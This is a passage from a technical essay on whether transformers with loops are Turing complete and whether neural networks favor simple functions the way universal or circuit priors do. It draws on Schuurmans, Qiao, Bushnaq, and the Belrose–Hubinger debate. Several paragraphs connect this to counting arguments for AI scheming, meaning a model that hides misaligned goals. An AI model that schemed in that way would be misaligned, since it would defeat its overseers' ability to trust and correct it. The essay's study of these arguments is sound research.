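The Turing-complete system in the last two rows is the network together with its loop and storage. The network alone maps a window to a token. Cui and colleagues point out that if the outside program can run Python, the whole system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does.

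### Demonstrations on deployed models

Dale Schuurmans has tried to show that an existing language model can be the processor in such a system without any change to its weights. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), he connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external read-write memory. With a fixed set of prompts, the combination simulated U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

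The weakness of this demonstration is that simple text-matching programs outside the model did part of the computation by interpreting its output and controlling the memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledge this and replace the external memory with the queue from the table above. The model reads a window of tokens at the front of a long sequence, its output goes to the end, and the window moves forward by one token. When the whole sequence fits into the window, this is the same as ordinary text generation. They admit that it is odd for longer sequences, because the model was trained to predict the token right after the window, not one at the end of the sequence.

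A small example shows how such a system can move a marker to the left. Let a capital letter stand for the marked symbol. At each step the system looks at the first two symbols, removes the first, and adds it to the end according to three rules. If neither symbol has the mark, the first stays as it is. If the second has the mark, the first receives it. If the first has the mark, it loses it. Starting from a b C d, the sequence becomes

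b C d a, then C d a B, then d a B c.

The mark has moved from c to b, and the sequence has rotated by one place. Moving the mark to the right is harder because the update to a symbol cannot directly use the symbol on its left. Schuurmans and colleagues move the mark right by sending signals around the loop, which takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps for a sequence of n symbols. On a tape of 1,000 cells, one move to the right takes about a billion steps.

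They translated U₁₅,₂ into a system of this kind with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. They then wrote one system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model applied every rule correctly when it always chose the most likely token. Every step of a computation uses one of these rules, so the check covers computations of any length, as long as the same input always gives the same output. If the model instead made a random error once in 10,000 steps, it would be unlikely to complete even one move to the right on a tape of 1,000 cells.

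The demonstration is sound, but the model only has to apply a table of 2,027 entries. A lookup table could replace the model, and the system would still be universal. The result shows more about how little a processor has to do when it has an unlimited queue than about language models. It does establish that an ordinary trained model can follow such a table from a prompt, which proofs with hand-built weights cannot show.

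### One transformer for all lengths, and agents

Qiao and colleagues (2026) state that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even if it can generate text before it answers. This seems to directly contradict Li and Wang. Their example is the series of sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, which all have different answers. If a network rounds every value to a fixed number of digits, its position labels eventually repeat, and attention weights that are too small become 0. The network must therefore give the same output for two different sums, and at least one of those outputs is wrong.

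The two theorems make different assumptions:

- Li and Wang use hard attention, while Qiao and colleagues use softmax and round every step of the calculation.
- Li and Wang's transformer sees only the last s tokens and has labels made for that s. The transformer of Qiao and colleagues sees the whole text and uses rotary position encoding, the standard method in current models.
- Li and Wang choose a new s for longer inputs. Qiao and colleagues fix one network for inputs of every length.

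The most important difference is whether anything may change with the length of the input. If we fix Li and Wang's window at 1,000 tokens, their network fails on the same sums, because all long sums of this kind end in the same 1,000 tokens. The two theorems therefore don't contradict each other. Qiao and colleagues describe most earlier proofs as building a separate transformer for each limit on length.

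They go on to prove that agents are Turing complete. Their agent consists of one transformer that decides when to stop, another that carries out single steps, a memory that can grow without limit, and four simple tools. The agent works in a loop:

1. The memory starts with the input.
2. The deciding transformer reads the memory and checks whether it contains the halting state.
3. If it does not, a tool prepares the relevant information, and the executing transformer computes the next step from it.
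4. Another tool writes the result into the memory, and the loop starts again.
5. When the halting state appears, a tool extracts the answer from the memory.

For a machine with |Q| states, both transformers have a constant number of layers and a precision proportional to log |Q|. Neither the number of layers nor the precision depends on the length of the input or the running time. For a machine that takes t steps, the deciding transformer runs at most t + 1 times. The tools are the same for every machine and run in time proportional to the length of their input. The two transformers can be one network with two different prompts.

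As with Schuurmans's systems, the unlimited part is outside the network. In the proof of Pérez and colleagues, attention had to find the symbol under the head in an ever longer history, which is why precision mattered. Here the tools handle the growing memory, and the executing transformer only has to compute one entry of a finite table. Unlike the negative theorem, which covers a network with only its own text, this theorem covers the network together with its loop, tools and storage.

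Qiao and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations, using three language models. In one arrangement, the model answered in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the model worked as an agent, repeatedly choosing one operation and calculating its result while the tools kept the expression up to date. At 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3 8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. Overall, GLM-4.5-Air got 72.9% of the expressions right in a single response and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but its formatting errors and cut-off answers rose from 11 to 90.

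The experiment supports the practical advice to store intermediate results outside the model. It does not test the theorem, because an expression with 30 operations is far too short for limited precision to make position labels repeat or for the window to fill up. The models' failures must therefore come from what they had learned.

### Existence and training

The theorems in this section establish that suitable weights exist. Li and Wang set theirs entry by entry, and Brösamle and Eckstein wrote a program that compiles a Turing machine into a transformer. Neither method involves training. Merrill and Sabharwal state that they studied what transformers can express, not what they can learn, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that expressibility does not generally imply learnability.

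In an extreme case that Li and Wang mention, a transformer of constant size could simulate Levin's universal search, an algorithm that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of k bits about 2^(−k) of the available time. If a problem's solutions are easy to check, the search solves it as fast as the best program for it, up to a constant factor. But that factor is about 2^k, so if the best program is 100 bits long, the search takes about 10^30 times longer than running that program alone. Weights for this search exist, but a network that had them would almost never finish a prediction in time, so they would be useless in practice and there is no reason to expect training to find them.

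Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku by imitating a standard search algorithm that fills in cells and backtracks when it gets stuck. With summaries that kept the text short, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole text failed beyond a certain length. Making them larger helped, but raising their numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect. This fits a theorem in which the network's size grows with the text better than one in which its precision grows. The experiment also shows that training can produce a network that executes a long algorithm reliably. However, the training examples spelled out every step of the search, so the network only had to learn to carry out the algorithm, not discover it.

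Qiao and colleagues prove a theorem in the opposite direction. If training leaves the weights with a continuous random distribution, and the network may use only a limited number of different texts as reasoning for each input, then the trained network has zero probability of doing arithmetic correctly at every length, even with unlimited precision. They prove this by showing that the suitable weights lie in regions that become infinitely thin as inputs get longer. The result is weak evidence about real training, because stored weights have finitely many possible values and so their distribution is not continuous. Also, a network that fails at some enormous length can still be right on every input that anyone will ever try.

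Schuurmans's second demonstration comes closest to showing that training produces a usable part of a universal machine, since nobody designed Gemini's weights for the task. But the program was in the prompt, so the model had learned to follow rules it was given rather than a particular program from its training data. Arguments about scheming concern which function training puts into the weights. A laptop can run any program, but we cannot infer from that which program is on its disk. Similarly, the Turing completeness of a model with its loop and storage does not imply that its weights are a random draw from the programs of a universal machine, or that training favors short programs.

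## Whether a bounded network can still weigh hypotheses like a universal prior

A finite network cannot run every program, but training might still favor functions with short programs over those with long ones. This depends on what share of the weight settings that fit the training data produces each function, and some functions may have a far larger share than others. Nora Belrose and Evan Hubinger argued about this in 2024 in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

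### The exchange between Belrose and Hubinger

The essay begins with a parody of the counting argument for scheming, about a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign an answer to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all the training problems right, but almost none of those do well on the rest, so the network would fail on new problems if training picked one at random. The network generalized, and Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are unsound here.

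Hubinger objected that the count in the parody should be over algorithms rather than functions. In his example, someone fitting a model to points on a line reasons that memorizing should win, because there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. According to Hubinger, there are also many ways to implement the line, since one can take the shortest program for it and add comments or other code that does nothing, and each result is a different program for the same line.

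Belrose replied that nothing about Turing machines carries over to networks, because deep learning searches the parameters of "an arithmetic circuit of fixed structure, size, and runtime". Solomonoff's prior penalizes program length, a speed prior also penalizes running time, and a circuit prior penalizes circuit size. These quantities are the same for every setting of a given network's weights, so Belrose called all three priors inapplicable.

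Hubinger answered that it is trivial to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. He also denied that his criticism depended on Solomonoff induction. He had used program length as a simple model to show that the parody was inconsistent, and he thought the model captured some facts about how networks generalize but got others badly wrong. Belrose didn't see how the formalism could be restricted to a fixed size, and asked for an example in which all programs have the same length or all circuits the same size.

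### Programs of one fixed length

The tape count behind the universal prior favors functions with short programs without an added preference for them, even though all the tapes have the same length and probability. If we treat each whole tape of T bits as a program, a function whose shortest program has k bits accounts for at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the tapes, because the other T − k bits are padding and can take any values.

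Another reader of the essay applied this to overfitting. Suppose a network amounts to a one-megabyte Python file, or 8 million bits. If a lookup table of the training data takes up half the file, the other half can contain anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such files. If a simple 1,000-byte rule fits the same data, comments can fill the remaining 7,992,000 bits in 2^7,992,000 ways. A file drawn at random from those that fit the data is therefore far more likely to contain the rule than the table.

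A limit on running time doesn't change this. If the machine stops every program after t steps, programs that need longer drop out, but the padding after the remaining programs can still be anything. The result is the resource-bounded universal prior. Circuits of a fixed size work similarly. If a function needs only ten gates in a list of 1,000, the other 990 can be wired in any way that doesn't affect the output.

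So Hubinger was right that a fixed size does not remove the preference for simple functions. But the argument requires a language in which programs can contain bits that don't affect the output. If every bit always mattered, each function might have only one program, and a uniform choice among programs would favor none of them. For networks, how strongly a uniform choice of weights favors a function depends on how many of the weights' bits that function leaves free.

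### Weights that make no difference

Suppose a network's weights have B bits, and setting m of them to certain values guarantees that the network computes a particular function. The other B − m bits are free, so a fraction of at least 2^(−m) of all settings compute this function. This is the padding argument applied to weight bits instead of program bits.

Unlike unread tape, however, an unused part of a network usually has to be switched off. Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming and 100 outgoing weights of 4 bits each. Setting all the outgoing weights to 0 removes its influence. If one of the 16 values of a weight is zero, this fixes 400 bits and leaves the 400 incoming bits free. Using the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, fixes fewer bits. If the bias is so negative that no allowed input can lift the sum above zero, a ReLU neuron always outputs 0, and all 800 weight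 bits are free. If one in 16 possible biases is negative enough, switching the neuron off this way takes only 4 bits.

Hubinger's reply partly answers Belrose's objection. All settings of the weights have the same length and running time, but they can differ in how much of the network they use. However, the number of bits that a function fixes depends on the architecture and need not be close to the length of the function's shortest program. Hubinger does not settle how close the two are.

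### An error bound for programs with limited time and memory

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the company Goodfire, made the comparison mathematical in *From SLT to AIT* (2025). SLT stands for singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function, and AIT for algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. Bushnaq first considers a learner that works with programs.

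The learner sees an input, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. It starts with equal weight on all programs of T bits, each of which outputs a probability for the label. Its prediction is the weighted average of these probabilities. After seeing each true label, it does a Bayesian update by multiplying each program's weight by the probability the program gave that label.

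If the learner gave probability p to the label that occurred, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015. Now let each program run for at most t steps on at most s cells of memory. For any program μ* that works within these limits, the learner's expected total loss satisfies

loss of the learner ≤ C(μ*) + loss of μ*,

where C(μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest version of μ* on the limited machine.

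By the padding argument, copies of μ* make up at least 2^(−C) of the initial weight. The probability that the learner assigns to the whole sequence of labels is a weighted average over all programs, so it is at least 2^(−C) times the probability that μ* assigns to the same sequence. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that of μ* by at most C bits.

Suppose a 500-bit program predicts with an average loss of 0.1 bits per label. Over 10,000 labels, the learner's total loss is at most 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 bits, or 0.15 per label. Over a million labels, it is at most 100,500 bits, or about 0.1005 per label. If a C-bit program predicts every label correctly and with certainty, its loss is 0, and the learner puts more probability on the wrong label at most C times, because each such error adds at least 1 bit of loss.

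The bound makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it still holds if the kind of input changes halfway through. Changing to another universal machine adds only the length of an interpreter, provided the new machine gets somewhat more memory and about t log t steps. But the bound helps only if some efficient program predicts the data well. Many real problems seem to have such a program, and Bushnaq writes that he does not know why.

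### The same bound for networks

In the second bound, weights take the place of programs. The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings within a box, such as every weight between −1 and 1, and updates in the same way. Choose any setting w* and any tolerance ε. Over N labels, the expected loss satisfies

loss of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + loss of w*.

The volume term C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* for every possible input. It is the number of bits needed to specify the network's function at w* to that precision. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses a volume instead of a number of programs.

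Suppose a model has three weights but only the first affects the output, and that weight can move by 0.01 in either direction before the log-probabilities change by more than ε. The permitted range is 0.02 out of 2, or one hundredth of the box, so C = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. If all three weights had to be equally precise, the permitted range would be one millionth of the box and C would be 19.9 bits. Each weight that doesn't affect the output therefore reduces C by 6.6 bits.

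A smaller ε improves the approximation but shrinks the permitted region. Suppose 100 weights matter in a network, C = 1,000 bits at ε = 0.001, and the permitted range of each weight shrinks in proportion to ε. Dividing ε by ten then adds 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits to C.

| Labels | ε | Volume term | Nε | Extra loss compared with w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | At most 1,100 bits |
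| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1,332 | 10 | At most 1,342 bits |
| 10 million | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10,000 | At most 11,000 bits |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 1,332 | 1,000 | At most 2,332 bits |

With more data, it pays to specify the function more precisely.

Standard singular learning theory uses a similar volume but requires agreement only on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq requires agreement on every input, so his bound still holds when the distribution changes. This stricter requirement makes the region smaller and the volume term larger. If certain inputs can never occur, such as images above some brightness, leaving them out may make the term smaller.

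The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, whatever the volumes are, so by itself it implies little about simplicity. In the illustrative model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, every setting has a share of at least 2^(−1.12 × 10^11). By the same reasoning, a Bayesian learner would lose at most 1.12 × 10^11 bits more than the best setting. Over ten trillion tokens, that is about 0.01 bits per token, even if simple functions had no advantage.

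One of Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, whose 2021 paper linked program length to singular learning theory, raised this objection to *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch by Bushnaq. On a discrete set of weights, the commenter wrote, any prior gives such a bound, and program length enters only if someone puts it into the prior. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior on the weights already includes it when the network can simulate a universal machine. Some weights would implement the machine and others would store its program, and a shorter program would leave more of the storage free.

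### Whether programs and networks can imitate each other cheaply

Bushnaq splits this idea into two conjectures, one for each direction.

Conjecture 1 is that a learner that uses programs should predict about as well as one that uses networks, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the architecture and small errors from rounding. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any desired precision. The padding argument suggests why the penalty is small. Suppose a program of c bits simulates the architecture and reads the bits that follow as weights. If those bits are random, the program runs a random network. A function computed by a fraction 2^(−m) of the weight settings then has a prior weight of at least 2^(−(c+m)) among programs.

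By a standard theorem of algorithmic information theory, a function with that much weight has a program of roughly c + m bits, although the program may take extremely long to run. So functions without short programs cannot take up large shares of a network's weight settings. This direction of the bias toward simplicity follows almost entirely from counting.

Conjecture 2 is that networks can imitate programs efficiently, so that every function with a short, fast program is computed by a large share of the weight settings. Bushnaq thinks it is false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is so broad that it includes a family of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. A single forward pass is also a poor candidate for satisfying the conjecture, because a short program can run for more steps than the pass can carry out. If no weight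 setting computes a function, its share is zero, however short its program is.

Recurrent networks and transformers that read back their own text are better candidates because they can simulate a universal machine with limited time and memory. He first expected this ability to be enough, but a proof for transformers was harder than he had thought. The theorems about Turing completeness show that at least one suitable setting exists, but Conjecture 2 requires suitable settings to make up about 2^(−k) of the total for every k-bit program, up to a constant factor.

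The difficulty comes from the unused weights. In the construction he tried, each bit of the program occupies a ReLU neuron. If the program is short, many of these neurons are spare, and a very negative bias can keep them off. Their other weights can then vary, but only within limits, because large enough weights would overcome the bias and switch the neurons back on. The conjecture holds only if the spare weights and biases can take any value.

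Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the network has room for a program of a million bits, each used neuron fixes 20 bits of its weights, and each spare neuron fixes 3 bits to stay off. A program of 1,000 bits then fixes

20 × 1,000 + 3 × 999,000 = 3,017,000 bits.

For a program of 2,000 bits, the total is 3,034,000 bits. The network is still biased toward shorter programs, but each extra bit of program adds 17 bits of weights instead of one. Every program stored this way also requires the 3 million bits for spare room, while functions that the network computes directly do not.

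In the discussion of *Proof idea*, Bushnaq provisionally estimated that his construction needs about (9/2 + 5d/2) × f bits of weights for each bit of program, where d is the width of the vectors that pass between layers and f is the number of bits per weight. With d = 512 and f = 16, the factor is about 20,500. The construction therefore guarantees a 100-bit program a share of around 2^(−2,000,000), compared with 2^(−100) under the universal prior. Bushnaq considered the construction very inefficient and hoped to bring the factor down to 1, but seven months later, in *From SLT to AIT*, he still had no proof that this was possible. The true share may be larger, since a network could compute the same function without simulating a machine.

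This figure affects arguments about training. A learner that needs 20,500 bits for each bit of program still ranks the stored programs by length, but it needs far more data to settle on even a moderately complex program. Until then, it can favor a function that the architecture happens to compute using few bits, even if that function's shortest program is longer.

### Why a learner needs some such preference

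Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) ask in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* what preference would explain why general-purpose models learn so many different things.

Their starting point is the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, and for each possible value of f(0), exactly 19^15 of them give that value. Most people would guess f(x) = x, so f(0) = 0. But

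f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19,

also fits, and it gives f(0) = 9. Nor does it help to insist on a small family of candidates, since each function belongs to some family of only 361 members. Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem to which the theorem applies. Every successful learner must therefore begin with a bias that did not come from data.

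Calling that bias "simplicity" is informative only if the functions it favors are also simple by an independent measure, such as program length. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can count as a preference for short descriptions if we choose a code that gives an object of probability p a description of about log₂(1/p) bits. Similarly, if we define a function's complexity as −log₂ of its share of the weight settings, networks favor simple functions by definition.

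They propose measuring program length relative to all the information the learner can already access, such as existing software and stored data. They prove that a Solomonoff predictor with this access loses only a limited number of bits more than any rival. Up to a constant, the limit is the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the predictor could not access. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contained a lot of this information.

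This is a strong argument for using the universal prior as a standard of good prediction. It is a much weaker argument for using the prior to describe networks, because the predictor in the theorem has unlimited time and no computer can run it. Whether frontier models roughly approximate that predictor is a separate, empirical question, and Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence that they do preliminary.

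The most relevant piece of that evidence is a 2024 theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about wide feedforward networks. Functions that a much narrower network could also compute occupy a disproportionately large region of the wide network's weight settings, so drawing random weights until the network fits the data is likely to produce a network equivalent to a narrow one. This is the padding argument with whole neurons as padding. But narrow networks correspond more closely to small circuits than to short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs.

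They also cite experiments by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on the outputs of random programs with a time limit so that its predictions would approximate Solomonoff induction. The preference for short programs is partly in the training data, and the trained network applies it to each new text. Belrose disputed a different claim, about which functions training selects. The two claims are related because data alone cannot determine what a network does on unseen inputs, so the network's success on them must also depend on some bias it had before training.

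### Learned algorithms inside networks

Looking inside trained networks provides more direct evidence. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning works because it performs a feasible search for simple algorithms that explain the data.

One of its two main examples is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. The network saw only part of the possible pairs, say 30%, and soon got all of them right while doing no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that it now represented each number as an angle on a circle. To add a and b, it combined their angles, and it scored each possible answer c with terms of the form

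cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. All these terms reach their maximum together when c is the correct answer, and for wrong answers they partly cancel out.

Both the memorized answers and this method fitted the training data almost perfectly, so something in the training process other than fit favored the method. The second example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers traced how detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies combine into a detector for cars. Detectors for simple features such as edges help detect many different objects.

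The essay answers Belrose's point about fixed size by comparing a network to an FPGA, a chip with a grid of logic components that an engineer can configure into a specific circuit. All configurations of the chip have the same length, but the circuits they produce can be simple or complicated, because a configuration may leave much of the grid idle. In the discussion of the essay, its author distinguished between the weights, the "effective program" they implement, and the function this program computes. Dead neurons and redundant structure can make the effective program much simpler than one would expect from the number of weights.

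The essay defines a program as a composition of simple pieces, each with only a few inputs, and notes that this definition leads to Boolean circuits. Both of its main examples are networks that compute their answer in a single pass. The evidence therefore supports a preference for small or reusable circuits at least as well as a preference for short programs, and the two preferences can rank the same functions very differently. The essay also cautions that its examples do not establish a consistent bias toward simplicity, and that researchers have rarely explained a network as completely as in these examples.

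### Gradient descent is a local search

All the bounds above apply to a learner that weighs every setting of the weights at once. Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the loss. It can reach a function only through a series of these changes, however large the function's share is.

A version of the parity problem shows the difference. Each input has 100 random bits, and the label is the parity of a fixed but hidden subset of them. There are 2^100 possible subsets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after 110 examples the expected number of wrong subsets left is about 2^(−10), or 0.001. A Bayesian learner that starts by giving equal weight to all subsets would by then almost certainly have found the right one. An ordinary program would too, because it can treat the examples as linear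 equations and solve them in roughly a million steps.

The gradient contains almost no information about the hidden subset. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient for a given weight depends on the hidden subset only through the correlation between the labels and the weight's effect on the output. The squares of these correlations, summed over all 2^100 subsets, cannot exceed the average squared effect of the weight. For a typical subset, the useful part of the gradient is therefore at most about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15), of the weight's typical effect. Distinguishing it from sampling noise would take around 2^100 examples.

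Kaarel Hänni gave this example in a discussion of slides in which Bushnaq had presented deep learning as a low-compute approximation of Solomonoff induction. Dmitry Vaintrob, another participant, concluded more generally that networks tend to learn solutions that differ only slightly from something they have already learned. In his view, the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer is not learnable in any interesting real-world case. He added that gradient descent might still solve parity by a longer route, such as first learning enough language and logic to work out the method.

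Bushnaq agreed that gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights after updating on the data. He described the slides as a simplified first picture, and *Proof idea* cites parity as something Bayesian learning can do and gradient descent cannot. He kept the weaker claim that each training step tends toward simple changes because far more weight settings correspond to them. He also argued that small local steps need not add up to a local search. For example, a car designer might first work on an idealized problem in which wheels turn without an engine, then return to the real problem with a better starting point.

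The weaker claim is plausible, but no theorem supports it yet, and the bounds do not apply to it. The network that learned addition modulo 113 did not behave like a Bayesian learner. The weight a Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis changes only when it sees new data, so it would have preferred the same function for as long as the training pairs stayed the same. The transformer was trained on the same pairs throughout, but it first memorized them and changed to the circular method much later. Trained networks probably also differ from Bayesian learners on pseudorandom functions, which are closely related to the cryptographic generators in Fortnow's theorem. Some parameter settings of a large network compute these functions, so a Bayesian learner would give them some weight, but gradient descent would almost never find them.

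Experiments that draw weights at random instead of using gradient descent provide evidence that the share of weight settings that produce a given behavior matters in practice. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had shown that a network that classified new images with 98.5% accuracy had close neighbors in weight space that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new images. Gradient descent did not reach these neighbors, either because such networks are rare or because of the path it takes. In a later study cited by Ebtekar and colleagues, Ping-yeh Chiang, Goldstein and others found that networks chosen by random search also generalize well, which suggests that rarity is at least part of the explanation. But random drawing is practical only for small problems, because if one weight setting in 2^40 fits the data, finding one takes about a trillion draws.

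## What a prior on circuit length would favor

A prior on circuit length is simple enough that we can calculate where it disagrees with a prior on program length. We can write circuits down with the plain wiring list used earlier for parity, which names the two wires that each gate reads. With n inputs and s gates, naming a wire takes log₂(s + n) bits, so the list takes about

2s log₂(s + n) bits,

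plus a few bits per gate for its type (AND, OR, XOR and so on). The circuit-length prior gives a function a weight of 2 to the minus the length of its shortest list. A circuit of 100 gates on 20 inputs takes about 1,400 bits, and one of 1,000 gates takes about 20,000.

### How few functions have small circuits

The result that almost all functions need large circuits goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949. Xu (2021), in *Separating Circuits*, gives a short proof by counting. A gate with two inputs has one of 16 types, and each of its inputs comes from one of n + s wires, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s lists of s gates. Renumbering the gates of a circuit changes the list but not the function. We can therefore divide by s!, the number of ways to number s gates, and the circuits compute at most

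(16(n + s)²)^s / s!

different functions.

Circuits with 20 inputs and 10,000 gates compute at most about 2^187,000 different functions, while there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits. Circuits of 49,000 gates compute at most about 2^1,030,000, so almost every function of 20 bits needs more than 49,000 gates. Most functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, which is 52,429 for 20 inputs.

The division by s! also shows that the plain list wastes bits. About 8,500 of the 20,000 bits for a 1,000-gate circuit record only the order in which the gates are numbered.

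In 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a construction that needs hardly more gates than Shannon's bound requires. For 20 inputs, Xu's version arranges the 2^20 answers in a grid, with 512 rows for the first nine input bits and 2,048 columns for the other eleven, and cuts the grid into strips of seven rows. Within a strip, each column is one of only 128 possible seven-bit patterns. The 2,048 columns must therefore repeat patterns many times, and the circuit can build each pattern once and use it for every column that has it. Xu's formula gives a total of about 240,000 gates, or fewer than one for every four answers.

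The ratio of the two bounds approaches 1 as n grows. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2023) quotes sharper versions, in which every function has a circuit of about (1 + 3 log n / n) × 2^n/n gates and most functions need about (1 + log n / n) × 2^n/n. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) notes that almost all functions with several output bits also need circuits close to the maximum size.

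For most functions, a circuit's description is no shorter than the truth table, which lists the output for every input. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) therefore treats Shannon's bound as a result about compression. An efficient encoding of a circuit with 2^n/n gates takes 2^n − 1 bits, one fewer than the truth table.

### From circuits to programs and back

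A function with a small circuit always has a short program, which consists of the circuit's wiring list and an interpreter of c bits that evaluates the gates in order. So

K(f) ≤ 2s log₂(s + n) + c,

if c also covers the gate types. The program is fast as well, because it evaluates each gate once. The universal prior therefore gives every function at least 2^(−c) times the weight that the circuit-length prior gives it.

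The converse is false. Consider a program that goes through all truth tables for 20 inputs in order, compares each with every circuit of up to 49,000 gates, and stops at the first table that none of these circuits computes, which must exist by the count above. The program is short, but its function has no circuit of 49,000 gates or fewer. Chen and colleagues use functions like this, defined by brute-force search, when they discuss lower bounds. The program would take far longer than any computer could run, and it has to be slow, because a fast one could be unrolled into a small circuit.

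For programs that people might run, nobody can prove that such a gap exists. Xu reports that the best lower bound for any explicit function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, is about 3.1n gates for n inputs, or about 62 gates for 20 inputs. So when a loop seems to need a huge circuit, we know only that nobody has found a smaller one. Some loops do have shortcuts. For example, adding 3 a million times gives the same result as adding 3,000,000 once.

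### Penalties on running time

Several measures lie between program length, which ignores running time, and circuit size, which penalizes every step. Leonid Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time t to the length of the program p:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x.

Running a thousand times longer adds only ten bits.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study two priors based on this idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program p with running time t a weight of about 2^(−2|p|)/t, and their own variant gives it a weight of 2^(−|p|)/t. In the variant, adding one bit to the program lowers its weight as much as doubling the running time. In Schmidhuber's version, it lowers the weight as much as quadrupling the running time, so that prior penalizes time less relative to program length. Filan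 and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes on the order of log n errors on the first n bits of any sequence that a program generates in polynomial time, so it can still learn a rule that requires a long loop.

KT complexity, despite its similar name, penalizes time much more heavily. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (Allender, Grochow and colleagues, 2017) defines it as |d| + T, where d is a description of a string and T is the number of steps needed to produce any one of its bits from d. If the string is a truth table, T is the time needed to compute the output for one input. An extra step adds as much to KT as an extra bit of description, which makes KT similar to circuit size.

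The similarity is loose, however. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) gives explicit bounds for a function of n bits with KT complexity κ and smallest circuit size s:

s ≤ Cκ²(κ² + n) and κ ≤ Cs²(log s + log n),

where C is a constant. They show that, as n grows, κ outgrows every power of n exactly when s does. They hardly constrain a single function. If κ = 1,000, n = 20 and C = 1, the first bound allows a trillion gates, although 240,000 are enough for any function of 20 bits.

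### A step repeated a million times

Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates turns one 20-bit state into another. The function to be learned starts from its 20-bit input, applies this step a million times, and returns the first bit of the result. Assume the step scrambles the state as a cipher would, so nobody knows a shortcut.

A program needs the wiring list of the step and a loop around it. The list takes

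2 × 1,000 × log₂ 1,020 ≈ 20,000 bits,

and the number of repetitions takes 20 more. The unrolled circuit has a billion gates, and its list takes

2 × 10^9 × log₂ 10^9 ≈ 6 × 10^10 bits.

A table of the answers to all 2^20 inputs has 1,048,576 bits, so it is about 57,000 times shorter than the unrolled circuit. The smallest known circuit is therefore a compressed table like Lupanov's, whose structure does not reflect the loop. Its 240,000 gates take 8.6 million bits as a plain list, and more efficient codes bring this closer to a million. Filling in the table requires running the loop on every input, which takes about 10^15 gate evaluations. The circuit-length prior depends only on the finished circuit, so this computation does not affect it.

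The next table compares the loop with the stored answers, counting one step per gate. Kt and the speed prior measure the time to print all the answers, while KT measures the time to print just one.

| Measure | Loop | Stored answers | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 20,000 | 1.05 million | Loop |
| Kt | 20,050 | 1.05 million | Loop |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, 2 × length + log₂ time | 40,050 | 2.1 million | Loop |
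| KT | 1 billion | 1.05 million | Stored answers |
| Circuit length | 60 billion | 1 to 9 million | Stored answers |

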